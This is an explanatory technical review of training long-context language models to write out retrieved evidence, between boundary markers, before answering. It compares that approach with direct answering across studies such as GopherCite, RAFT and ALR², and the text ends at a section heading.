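# Training Long-Context Language Models to Retrieve Before They Answer: Does a Marked Retrieval Step Make Answers More Grounded?

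## What it means for an answer to be grounded in a long input

A long-context language model accepts very long inputs, from tens of thousands of tokens to a million or more (a token is a word or a piece of one). A user can give it a whole collection of documents, such as every contract a company signed in a year, and ask a question about them. The model may answer straight from the full input, which is called direct answering, or it may first write out the supporting passages, or their numbers, and then answer from those. Retrieve-then-generate fine-tuning trains a model to do the latter in one continuous output. The part of the output that holds the evidence is called the retrieval step, and a boundary marker (a tag or special token) shows where it begins and ends.

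A grounded answer is supported by the retrieved evidence and depends on it. A reader can check support by comparing the answer with the evidence, but reading the output is not enough to establish dependence, which concerns how the model arrived at the answer.

In most writing on language models, "retrieval" means a search by a program outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), that program searches the collection first, and the model reads only what the search returns. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), a comparison by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, used an ordinary version that cut the texts into 300-word chunks, ranked them by how close their meaning was to the question, and gave the model the top five. The model then read about 1,500 tokens instead of the full 10,000 to 100,000, which made RAG much cheaper. But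 the model never reads a passage that the search misses. On HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from two Wikipedia articles, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 62 out of 100 with the full text and 48 with the five chunks. Many of the failures came from questions where a reader must know one fact before searching for the next.

In the retrieval step, a long-context model searches its own input rather than an outside source. Everything is already in the input, so no text is lost before it reaches the model, and the model has to find the relevant passages itself.

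### Why long inputs cause errors

Most of a long input is irrelevant to any one question. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced LOFT, a benchmark with inputs of up to a million tokens. In its 128,000-token version of HotpotQA, the input holds 1,222 passages, and a question needs only the two "gold" passages that human annotators marked as supporting the correct answer. Studies differ on how the position of the gold passages affects performance. Lee and colleagues found that retrieval got worse as these passages moved towards the end of the input. In Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023), the small Claude Instant model answered more accurately when the relevant passage was closer to the end.

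All the other passages are distractors. LOFT's distractors are random passages, so most of them concern a different subject and are easy to rule out. A later benchmark, ICR², uses distractors that look relevant. Real collections contain many of these harder distractors, such as last year's version of the same contract or the record of a second patient with the same surname.

A model can also answer correctly from memory, without using the input, because models are trained on Wikipedia and many test questions come from it. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* gives an example in which a model answered "meticulously", exactly matching the reference answer, although the word appeared nowhere in the supplied text. The researchers added an instruction to answer only from the provided passage, but left the wider problem open. Relying on memory does little harm when it agrees with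 the documents, but a good deal when the documents are newer than the training data or correct a common belief. Long reasoning can make the problem worse, since models in the RecaLLM experiments retrieved less well after it.

Mai and Attia (2025) warned in *HELM Long Context* that a model that accepts long inputs does not necessarily use them well. Several benchmarks measure this difference. RULER has 13 tasks in four groups: retrieval, tracing a chain of references, aggregation and question answering. HELMET covers seven kinds of task, most of them closer to real use, including summarising, answering with citations and answering questions about long documents.

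By late 2026 the best models find things in long inputs very reliably. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that model's results on MRCR, a test that uses long artificial conversations containing several similar pieces of writing. The model must reproduce a particular one, such as the second poem about tapirs in the example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*. With eight similar pieces, GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Not every current model stays this accurate as inputs grow. On Google's version of the test, which is not comparable with OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists 91.8% at 128,000 tokens and 54.0% at a million.

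Reasoning over the material is harder than finding it. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (Subquadratic, December 2, 2026) reports that the company's model scored 92.6% on RULER at four million tokens but 68% on LongBench v2. The gap probably comes from the questions rather than the length, because most LongBench v2 texts are under 128,000 words. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *LongBench v2*, told their question writers to avoid simple retrieval, and human experts with a search function got only 53.7% right within 15 minutes. None of these scores measures whether an answer depended on the evidence. This is hardly a problem on MRCR, because a model can't have memorised its artificial conversations.

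### Four measures, and an answer that passes three

Answer accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Exact match gives a point only if the answer matches the reference word for word, usually ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "Copenhagen", the answer "Copenhagen, Denmark" gets 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1. The wrong answer "not Copenhagen" gets the same scores, which helps explain why Bai and colleagues call F1 unreliable and use multiple-choice questions.

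Retrieval recall is the share of gold passages that the model names or copies. A model that named every passage in the input would score 100%, so recall means little without a count of the other passages the model retrieved. Measuring recall also requires gold passages, which is one reason studies often use the same few datasets. HotpotQA comes with its supporting sentences marked. Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into Google Search, with answers in Wikipedia articles. FEVER tests whether a model can tell if Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it.

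Copy accuracy is the share of quoted text that appears in the input. Models sometimes invent quotations, and Anthropic warned in *Minimizing hallucinations*, an older page of developer documentation, that this happens more often with documents of under 300 words. A program can check copy accuracy by string matching, so it is the easiest of the four measures to compute. It doesn't measure relevance, since a perfectly copied sentence may be unrelated to the question.

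Dependence on evidence is how much the answer would change if the retrieved evidence changed. A single output isn't enough to determine this, so measuring it requires changing the evidence and running the model again.

Suppose an input holds 500 encyclopaedia passages, and the question is where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. Passage 112 names the architect, Jørn Utzon. Passage 287 gives his birthplace as Copenhagen. Passage 301, a hard distractor, describes his childhood in Aalborg. The model copies passages 112 and 287 between its boundary markers and answers "Copenhagen". The answer is right, retrieval recall is two out of two, and every copied word occurs in the input.

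An experimenter now edits passage 287 to give Aarhus as the birthplace and runs the model again. The model copies the altered passage correctly but still answers "Copenhagen", which it had learned in training. The answer did not depend on the quotation in either run, but only the second run showed this.

The experimenter could also leave the input unchanged and alter only the copied text before the model answers. If the model still answers "Copenhagen", it may have relied on memory, or it may have used the original passage, which is still in the input. In the second case, the answer depends on the document but not on the quotation.

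An easier check is closed-book accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly with the documents removed. Lee and colleagues measured it for Gemini 1.5 Pro, using at most 100 questions from each set. On Natural Questions, the model scored 0.84 with the documents and 0.37 without them. On HotpotQA, it scored 0.75 and 0.33. With only the passages' titles and numbers in the input, it scored 0.39 on Natural Questions, only slightly more than with no documents. The documents' text therefore contributed much of the model's accuracy, but memory could account for up to 44% of the correct answers on each set, and the averages do not show which ones.

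Using documents newer than the training data makes it less likely that a model can answer correctly without the document, but doesn't rule it out. For a 2023 test, Anthropic chose a government document published after the model's training data ended and wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. When given a random section that did not contain the answer, Claude Instant was still right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Newer models are not necessarily more reluctant to answer from memory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declines fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

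### From quoting afterwards to quoting first

Two kinds of training recur in this work. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example outputs, here ones that already contain the evidence and the answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries several outputs of its own, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a form of RL that compares each output with others for the same question. The model writes a group of outputs, each output *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ, and the push towards or away from it is

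*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If one output in four earns a point, training makes the model more likely to produce that output and less likely to produce the other three. The model learns nothing from the question if all four earn the same reward. A reward based only on correctness is the same whether the model remembered the answer or found it in the documents.

Training models to show their evidence predates million-token inputs. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind system. The model read up to 4,096 tokens of web pages found by Google Search, then wrote a claim, a document title and a quotation, each inside fixed punctuation marks that a program could recognise. The researchers began with SFT on outputs that human raters had judged both plausible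 and supported. After only 60 training steps, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time on new material. For the rest, the researchers could restrict the model, while it was quoting, to text that occurred in the source. They then used RL, with a reward model that predicted which of two responses raters would prefer. Raters found 80% of GopherCite's responses good on a selection of Natural Questions, and 67% on questions that called for an explanation.

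GopherCite wrote its answer before its quotation. In terms of probability, its output came from the product

P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents).

The quotation does not appear in the first factor, so the answer cannot depend on it: when the model writes the answer, the quotation does not exist yet. A model that retrieves first reverses the order:

P(quote | question, documents) × P(answer | quote, question, documents).

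Here the answer can depend on the quotation, but it doesn't have to, because the model can also use the documents and its memory. Menick and colleagues wrote that, in their version, they had made no attempt to guarantee that the quotation reflected the model's actual reason for its claim. A claim can also be false even when the quotation supporting it is real. In *GopherCite*, a blog post about the system, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) showed it answering that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, with the company's slogan as evidence.

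Developers were soon advised to get the same quote-first order through prompting alone. In a 2023 test, Anthropic stitched sections of the government document into inputs of roughly 70,000 to 95,000 tokens. It compared prompts that only asked the question with prompts that had the model first copy relevant quotations into a scratchpad. The quotations helped in every head-to-head comparison but slowed responses slightly. Accuracy for Claude 2, the larger model, rose from 93.9% with a bare prompt to 96.1% with the best prompt, but the best prompt also contained worked examples, so the gain cannot be attributed to quotations alone. Accuracy sometimes fell when the relevant passage was at the very end of the document. Anthropic scored only the answers and did not check whether the quotations were genuine or whether the answers followed from them.

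Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still tells developers to have the model quote the relevant parts of long documents, inside tags, before carrying out the task. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends word-for-word extraction for documents of more than 20,000 tokens, and its sample prompt tells the model to base its analysis only on the extracted quotations. It also suggests a check that follows GopherCite's order, in which the model drafts its text, looks for a quotation to support each claim, and deletes any claim without one. Neither page gives measurements of how much these steps help current models. The full documents remain in the input while the model writes its answer, so nothing in such a prompt enforces the instruction to use only the quotations.

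## How the training examples are built and what the markers do

A prompt can ask a model to quote passages before it answers, but fine-tuning makes the model more likely to do so and to pick the right ones. This training requires example outputs that contain the evidence, and an objective that covers both the evidence and the answer.

### The objective

Write *q* for the question, *c* for the long input, *z* for the evidence that the model writes out and *y* for the answer. Li, Verga and colleagues (2024), in *ALR²*, started from RAG, where one system searches and another answers. They gave both jobs to a single language model and used the long input itself as the thing to search:

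p(*y* | *q*, *c*) = Σ_*z* p(*z* | *q*, *c*) × p(*y* | *q*, *c*, *z*).

Each term of the sum is the quote-first product given earlier, with *z* as the quotation. *Eliciting In-context Retrieval and Reasoning for Long-context Large Language Models* (Qiu, Embar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ICR² benchmark, uses the same factorisation.

Strictly, the sum runs over every text the model might write as evidence, which is far too many to compute. Training uses a single term, with the gold evidence *z*\* and the correct answer *y*\*. For each example the objective is

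log p(*z*\* | *q*, *c*) + log p(*y*\* | *z*\*, *q*, *c*),

and training minimises its negative, averaged over the examples. No term in the sum can be negative, so the probability of the correct answer is at least as large as this one term, and raising the term raises that minimum. Each logarithm also splits into one part per token: the log-probability of that token given everything before it. This is ordinary next-token training, so the method needs no change to the model's architecture.

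The objective doesn't quite match how people use the model. Training scores the answer given the gold evidence, regardless of what the model would have retrieved. In use, the model has to answer from its own retrieval, which may be wrong. Suppose it finds the right passages for 70% of questions, and correctly answers 90% of those and 20% of the others. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Training directly targets the 70% and 90% rates. It does little for the 20% rate, because no example has the model answer after retrieving the wrong passage.

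Reinforcement learning narrows this gap because the reward is based on outputs that contain the model's own retrieved evidence, including any mistakes. *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) both use SFT to teach the format and then continue with GRPO.

### Where the example evidence comes from

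The simplest source is a dataset in which people have already marked the gold passages. Li and colleagues used the supporting sentences in HotpotQA, typically two to six per question. For SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, they used the sentence that contained the answer. Qiu and colleagues drew 25,000 training examples from four datasets that link each question, claim or conversation to the Wikipedia passages behind the reference answer. For the ICR² inputs, they used search programs to find hard distractors, removed any that contained the answer word for word, and shuffled the passages so that their position did not reveal which ones were gold.

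Other researchers wanted examples with quotations inside a chain of reasoning, and no dataset had these, so they used language models to write them. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, gave GPT-4 the question, the documents and the correct answer, and asked for reasoning that quoted the documents. Wang and colleagues had one model reason its way to an answer, kept the correct attempts, and had a second model work the gold facts into the reasoning. Whitecross and Rahimi had GPT-5.2 rewrite the reasoning of six other models, adding a quotation from the input wherever the reasoning relied on it. GPT-5.2 added too many quotations when they also showed it irrelevant documents, so they showed it only the gold ones.

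In all three cases, the model that placed the quotations already had the answer or the reasoning that led to it, even though the finished example puts the evidence first. A model trained on such examples learns to write the evidence before the answer, but it doesn't necessarily learn to get its answer from the quotation.

RAFT also includes examples that work against grounding. For a fraction of the questions, Zhang and colleagues removed the gold document, left only distractors, and kept the same target output. They wanted the model to memorise some answers because they were preparing it for a single subject area. If the target output still includes its quotation, these examples train the model to quote text that isn't in its input.

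### One question in four formats

Qiu and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with the question "Where are the giant redwoods located in California?" The reference answer is Humboldt County. The gold passage, PSG002, comes from the article on Redwood National and State Parks and mentions the county only in a sentence about where a *Star Wars* film was shot. One distractor, PSG100, is about a chain of amusement parks with a branch in Redwood City.

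The table gives four possible target outputs for this question. Its token counts are round figures for illustration and leave out the markers.

| Format | What the model learns to write | Evidence tokens | Answer tokens | Evidence as share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Humboldt County | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Full passage | the whole text of PSG002, then Humboldt County | 100 | 4 | 96% |
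| Passage number | PSG002, then Humboldt County | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Short quote | "Tall Trees Redwood Grove in the northern part of Humboldt County", then Humboldt County | 15 | 4 | 79% |

Qiu and colleagues trained models on the first three formats. The short quote is closer to what RAFT and the later systems use.

The answer's share of the target matters because training programs commonly average the loss over all target tokens. Each answer token carries a quarter of the weight in the direct format and less than a hundredth in the full-passage format. When a question has two gold passages, the answer's share falls further, to 2% of the target.

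However, these shares overstate how much of the training goes into copying. Each token adds −log p to the loss, so a token the model already predicts well adds almost nothing. Suppose the model is unsure which passage to copy and gives the first token of the right one a probability of 0.3, then gives each of the other 99 tokens 0.99. The first token adds 1.20 to the loss, and the other 99 together add about 1.00. If the model gives the first answer token 0.8 and each of the remaining three 0.99, the answer adds 0.25. Choosing the passage then accounts for about half of the loss, copying it for two fifths, and the answer for a tenth. If the model writes the passage number instead of the passage, and is equally unsure which to choose, the choice accounts for about 81% of the loss.

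Training with the number therefore concentrates on selecting the right passage. A model can't have memorised the number, because the passages are in random order, whereas it may have memorised a Wikipedia sentence. But the number carries no content, so to use PSG002 the model has to go back to the passage itself, thousands of tokens earlier. This also affects the second search in questions that need two facts. In the Sydney Opera House example, a model that has just copied passage 112 has the architect's name in the text it just wrote when it looks for his birthplace, while a model that wrote only "112" has to get the name from the original passage.

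A short quote takes few tokens and a reader can check it quickly, but it may leave out something the answer needs. The redwoods quote leaves out the article's title, which shows that the trees are in a park. "Redwood National and State Parks" would be a sensible answer, but exact match would score it as wrong.

### Kinds of marker

The systems mark the evidence differently, even though the evidence itself can look the same. Li and colleagues wrote the gold facts as a bulleted list inside a fixed template. RAFT surrounds each quotation with the words begin_quote and end_quote, each set between hash signs. Qiu and colleagues use an opening and a closing tag containing the word RETRIEVAL, as do Wang and colleagues. Whitecross and Rahimi added two new tokens to the model's vocabulary, one to start a quotation and one to end it.

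A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually breaks a plain-text tag into several pieces and may join a piece to the neighbouring text. *LLMON* (2026), a proposal for a markup language built from special tokens, points out that such tokens are never split and never merge with the text around them. A plain-text bullet or tag may also occur in the documents themselves, and a program then can't tell whether the model has started a new piece of evidence or copied the marker from the source.

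Plain-text markers also take up more of the output. In the passage-number format, two single-token markers make up two of the target's nine tokens. If each marker is instead a four-token plain-text tag, the tags make up eight of fifteen tokens.

A new token has no learned embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model), so Whitecross and Rahimi set each new token's embedding to the average of all existing ones. They then trained only the new embeddings for five passes through the data, followed by the whole model for one more pass at a lower learning rate. GPT-5.2, which prepared the examples, didn't have the new tokens in its vocabulary, so it wrote ordinary tags that the researchers later replaced with the tokens.

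Any of these markers lets a program extract the evidence and calculate retrieval recall and copy accuracy. Li and colleagues measured both from a bulleted list. Reinforcement learning relies more on the markers, because the program has to score thousands of outputs without human help. Wang and colleagues reward an output if it contains the tags and everything between them occurs in the input. They call this "a rather loose constraint". For example, a copied sentence about a basketball team would earn the reward on the redwoods question. However, they don't need gold passages at this stage. Whitecross and Rahimi instead reward quotations that overlap with gold passages.

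Markers also let researchers intervene while the model is writing. Once the closing marker appears, a program can block the model's attention to the original documents, as Qiu and colleagues did, or swap the quotation for an altered one. The opening marker can switch on constrained decoding, which in RecaLLM limits the model to text that occurs in the input or in its own earlier output. In all these cases an outside program uses the marker, and whether the marker also helps the model to answer is a separate question.

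### Why retrieving first might help

One argument for retrieving first is that it turns a long problem into a short one. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Command R+, all models from 2024 or earlier, on random ten-letter passkeys hidden in up to 128,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Most of the models could find a passkey at any length and pick the right one of two. When they had to join two passkeys, they did well on short inputs but much worse on long ones. Joining two strings is trivial once they are next to each other, so writing them out first should help.

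But the model still has the whole input when it answers, so the task becomes a short-context one only if the model learns to ignore *c* once it has *z*, which the training objective doesn't require.

Another argument for including gold evidence in the training target is that a direct-answer example supplies the answer but not its location in the documents. If the model can already answer from memory, the loss starts low, and training does little to make it use the documents. This is common. Before fine-tuning, the Mistral-7B model that Qiu and colleagues trained correctly answered 49% of the Natural Questions items and 73% of the FEVER items in ICR² with the documents removed. Gold evidence adds a target that the model usually can't produce from memory. Zhang and colleagues also found that with only short answers as targets, the loss fell quickly and the model began to overfit, learning the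 training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

The argument from proximity is more specific. The prompts in ICR² are about 20,000 tokens long, so the gold passage may be many thousands of tokens away from the answer, while a copy of it is right beside the answer. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Macro Retrieval*, argue that this closeness itself makes answers more accurate. They offer a theoretical reason, based on rotary position embeddings, a common way of telling a model where each token stands. With these, the attention score between two tokens at a distance Δ has the form

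Σᵢ [*a*ᵢ cos(Δθᵢ) + *b*ᵢ sin(Δθᵢ)],

where the θᵢ are fixed frequencies and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ depend on the two tokens. At large distances the fast waves tend to cancel out, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the expected contribution of evidence falls steadily with distance. That doesn't follow from the formula alone. A sum of waves goes up as well as down, and training shapes *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, so a model can learn to attend strongly to distant tokens.

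They also reproduce a well-known result from 2023, in which GPT-3.5 read 20 documents and did worst when the one containing the answer was in the middle. This only partly supports their argument, because a document at the very beginning is further from where the model writes its answer than one in the middle, yet GPT-3.5 did better with it. The LOFT and Anthropic results show opposite effects of position, so they don't suggest a simple effect of distance either.

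Feng and colleagues' own system comes closer to a direct test. It searches Wikipedia with an outside program, as in RAG, but its last stage resembles a retrieval step. The model saves important facts in a small store while reasoning, then fetches each one just before using it in the answer. They compared this with a version that received all the saved facts at once, at the start of the answer. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several facts, their 7-billion-parameter model had an exact match score of 24.12% when it fetched each fact as needed and 23.38% when it received them all at once. MuSiQue has 2,417 test questions, so the difference is about 18 questions, which chance could easily produce.

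The comparison also barely varies the distance between the facts and the answer. On MuSiQue the whole store averages 88 tokens, so the facts were close to the answer in both versions. The case for a retrieval step depends on whether having the facts 100 tokens away is better than having them 20,000 tokens away, but this comparison only tests 10 tokens against 100.

The full system scored 24.12% on MuSiQue, compared with 22.30% for ReSearch, an earlier method that searches only while reasoning. On sets of five MuSiQue questions joined into one, it scored 8.4% and ReSearch scored 5.7%. But its training also rewarded the model for saving the right facts and for giving an answer that agreed with them, so proximity may not explain the higher scores. This research gives little direct evidence that proximity helps, though it doesn't rule out a benefit.

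### Why it might not

A retrieval step adds a new source of error. Li and colleagues give the example of a question that asks what device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program the Apple Remote was designed for. The correct answer is the keyboard function keys. A model that they had prompted, but not trained, to retrieve first wrongly listed the Siri Remote as compatible with the program, and so it answered "Siri Remote". The more closely a model follows its retrieval step, the more likely a retrieval error is to make its answer wrong.

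The question may also not contain enough information to find everything at the start. Whitecross and Rahimi make this objection to earlier methods, including ALR². If the model has to solve an equation to learn which row of a table it needs, it can't copy the row first. Their model can therefore start a quotation at any point in its reasoning.

Longer outputs take longer to generate because a model reads its input largely in parallel but writes one token after another. In the redwoods example, copying the passage makes the output 26 times as long as the direct answer. The relative increase is much smaller for a model that already writes long reasoning. On MuSiQue, the system of Feng and colleagues wrote 505 tokens on average and took about 6.8 seconds, compared with 483 tokens and about 6.3 seconds for ReSearch.

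The longer retrieve-first formats are also harder to learn. When Qiu and colleagues trained on 10,000, 15,000 and 25,000 examples, having fewer examples hurt these formats more than it hurt direct answering.

### Taking the markers away

A model trained to retrieve first differs from a direct-answer model in that it writes out evidence and puts markers around it. If it does better, either the evidence or the markers could be the cause. Qiu and colleagues separated the two in an appendix by training the same formats without the RETRIEVAL tags. The table averages their scores, all for Mistral-7B. Most tasks are scored by exact match, but one of the four in ICR² is a dialogue task scored by word overlap.

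| Format | LOFT (three tasks) | ICR² (four tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.533 | 0.603 |
| Full passages, no tags | 0.533 | 0.595 |
| Full passages, tags | 0.587 | 0.600 |
| Passage numbers, no tags | 0.483 | 0.585 |
| Passage numbers, tags | 0.550 | 0.590 |

On LOFT, copying the passages improved on answering directly only with tags. On ICR², neither copying the passages nor adding tags made a noticeable difference. All the models had trained on ICR² examples, so one possible explanation is that the tags help a model apply the procedure to inputs unlike those it trained on.

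Qiu and colleagues conclude that clearly marking the retrieval step is "crucial", a claim too strong for these results. Each task had only 100 test cases. On LOFT, the full-passage model answered 16 more of the 300 questions correctly with the tags than without them. The standard error of that difference would be about 11 if the two versions had been tested on separate samples. They answered the same questions, so the comparison is probably somewhat more precise. The tags also didn't help in every case, since the passage-number model scored 0.58 without them and 0.54 with them on LOFT's HotpotQA questions. The appendix gives only one score per version, without showing how much scores vary between training runs.

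The experiment doesn't show why the tags help. They might show the model where the evidence ends and the answer begins. They might also help by giving it a few more tokens to work with before it answers. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) describes earlier research in which models trained with meaningless extra tokens before the answer did better on several benchmarks. There also seems to be no published study that compares plain-text tags with new vocabulary tokens while keeping the copied evidence the same. RecaLLM used both, but at different stages, and never compared them.

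Such a study would train one base model on five versions of the same questions and passages: a direct answer, evidence with no marker, evidence in plain-text tags, evidence between new tokens, and the same new tokens around meaningless filler of the same length as the evidence. The filler version would show how much of any improvement comes from the extra tokens alone. Each version would need several training runs. Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points would take roughly 1,600 test questions per version, or fewer if the analysis compared the versions question by question.

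## The first comparisons with direct answering, 2024

In 2024, three groups fine-tuned models to write out evidence before answering and compared them with models fine-tuned to answer directly. Zhang and colleagues published RAFT in March, and two more comparisons, including ALR², followed in October. All three used models much weaker than today's. Only ALR² tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and only ALR² scored the retrieved text as well as the answers.

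### Comparisons on shorter inputs

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on questions that were each paired with about five documents, usually one gold document and four distractors. They also trained a version that wrote only the answer, to find out what the quoted reasoning contributed.

| Test set | Answer only | Quoted reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed QA | 68.30 | 73.30 |
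| HotpotQA | 25.62 | 35.28 |
| Hugging Face | 59.07 | 74.00 |
| Torch Hub | 86.56 | 84.95 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 83.21 | 86.86 |

PubMed QA consists of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research. In the last three sets, the task is to write code that calls a machine-learning model, with the documentation as input. Reasoning helped on four of the five sets, but the experiment removed the reasoning and the quotations together, so the effect of the quotations alone is unknown. The three programming sets also came with reasoning already written, so the largest gain, on Hugging Face, may have little to do with quoting.

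Memorization is a bigger problem here than in most later work, because RAFT trains and tests a model on the same collection of documents. On Torch Hub, a Llama 2 model trained only on questions and answers scored 84.94 with no documents in its input, while RAFT scored 84.95 with documents.

One of the printed outputs answers a question about a screenwriter who has credits for *Evolution* and also worked on a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. RAFT correctly answers David Weissman, but its reasoning gives Cage and Leoni as the stars of *Evolution*, when according to the provided document they starred in *The Family Man*. The output also contains no marked quotations, although the training examples did.

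Later work also raises doubts about how much RAFT's mix of gold documents and distractors would help a stronger model. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of choosing training documents, but didn't test quoting. On TriviaQA, the best choice beat the worst by 7.4 points with Llama 2 and by only 2.5 with Llama 3.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, used up to 40 passages of under 100 words each. They trained Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 50,000 examples from four datasets. One version of each model learned to give only the answer, and another learned to begin with a paragraph explaining which passages were relevant. On nine datasets not used in training, with at most 1,000 questions from each, the models that wrote the paragraph did consistently better. The researchers published this comparison only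 as graphs, so it is hard to say how large the improvement was.

In one example, the question was which English chemist discovered the most elements. The model trained to answer directly chose William Ramsay. The model that explained itself picked out a passage crediting Humphry Davy with nine elements, answered "Humphry Davy", and added that a document crediting someone with more would override this one. This reads as a grounded answer should, but only changing the passage would show whether the model's answer would change too.

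The paragraphs had no boundary markers and didn't have to quote anything, so a program can't easily extract the evidence and check it. Gemini 1.5 Pro was given the correct answer when it wrote the training paragraphs. If no passage fitted that answer, it was instructed to explain the answer from its own knowledge, which teaches the trained model to do the same. The models trained to explain could also write up to 256 tokens, compared with 32 for the others, and the extra tokens may account for some of the improvement.

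### The passkey test behind ALR²

ALR² grew out of the passkey tests described earlier, in which most models could find a random string in a long text but struggled to join two. Li and colleagues gave half of each ten-letter key to "Alice" and half to "Bob", and hid the halves 30% and 60% of the way through the text. Joining the halves gave the same string that models had to find whole in the easiest version of the test.

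They then prompted Command R+ to list the relevant sentences before joining the halves. When answering directly, the model had succeeded 70% of the time at 16,000 tokens, 16% at 32,000, and never at 64,000 or 128,000. When it listed the sentences first, it succeeded 84% of the time at 16,000 tokens, 86% at 32,000, and 56% at 64,000, but still never at 128,000.

### One model trained two ways

The main experiment used Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model made by Cohere, where most of the researchers worked. They fine-tuned it twice on the same data: 25,000 questions from SQuAD, 5,000 from HotpotQA, and 1,600 simple tasks that involved finding a planted number. The inputs ranged from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. One version learned to answer directly, while the other, ALR², learned to list the supporting sentences and then answer after a second instruction.

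Each test used 500 questions, and the inputs went up to 128,000 tokens, four times the longest fine-tuning example. The scores are exact match.

| Input tokens | HotpotQA, direct | HotpotQA, facts first | SQuAD, direct | SQuAD, facts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 72.8 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 89.8 |
| 8K | 71.4 | 76.8 | 54.2 | 63.0 |
| 16K | 72.0 | 77.2 | 68.6 | 64.0 |
| 32K | 69.1 | 76.6 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
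| 64K | 67.4 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 66.6 |
| 128K | 57.4 | 75.2 | 53.2 | 71.2 |
| Overall | 68.3 | 76.7 | 64.2 | 72.1 |

Most of the advantage comes from inputs longer than the fine-tuning examples. On HotpotQA, listing facts first scored about 6 points higher on average than answering directly for inputs up to 32,000 tokens, and 14 points higher for longer ones. On SQuAD, the differences were about 3 and 17 points. Longer training examples might have helped the direct version catch up, but Li and colleagues didn't try this.

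The SQuAD scores are erratic. The direct version scored 80.8 at 4,000 tokens, 54.2 at 8,000 and 78.2 at 32,000, and length can't explain a fall followed by a recovery. With 500 questions, the standard error of a score is only about 2 points. ALR² also dipped at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, which suggests that the test inputs at those lengths were different in some way. Its 4.6-point loss at 16,000 and its 4.4-point gain on HotpotQA at 4,000 could both be chance, but the 17.8-point gain at 128,000 is far too large for that.

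On HotpotQA, fine-tuning of any kind mattered more than the retrieval step. Command R scored 45.9 before training and 68.3 after training to answer directly. Some of that rise probably came from learning the expected wording, since exact match gives no credit for a correct answer phrased differently. Wording probably also explains some of ALR²'s lead over GPT-4, which scored 54.8 without fine-tuning on these datasets. On the planted-number tasks, the versions with and without the retrieval step both scored above 99.7. Those tasks require only finding and copying, so a separate retrieval step has little to add.

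Besides the retrieval step, the two versions differed in where they put the question. The direct-answer prompt put it only after the documents, while the ALR² prompt put it both before and after them. These models process text from left to right, so only ALR² could use the question to pick out relevant passages while processing the documents. Li and colleagues didn't test how much of the gain came from this difference, which could matter most on the longest inputs.

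Direct-answer SFT may also be a weak baseline. *Exploring Fine-Tuning for In-Context Retrieval...* (Molfese, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) found that it made a model less accurate, whereas RL that rewarded only the answer improved the model. However, *LongRLVR* (2026) found that retrieval recall soon stopped improving with an answer-only reward.

### Questions from unseen datasets

Li and colleagues also tested both versions on two datasets they hadn't used for training. On StrategyQA, the direct version scored 59.7 and ALR² scored 71.5. On TriviaQA, the scores were 71.7 and 74.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

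StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Guessing gets about half of them right, and the direct version did only a little better. Listing facts lets the model work through the steps in writing. It might have done as well with ordinary written reasoning that quoted nothing, but the experiment did not test this.

*REFACT* (Jin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models, which already reason in writing, to restate facts from the input as they reasoned, using SFT and then RL. The 8-billion-parameter model's average F1 on five sets of questions rose from 56.0 to 58.4, and its output fell from 1,177 tokens to 677. The F1 gain is much smaller than ALR²'s, as one would expect if some of ALR²'s gain came from having room to reason. However, the two gains aren't directly comparable, because the models, tests and scoring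 differ.

### Prompting and over-retrieval

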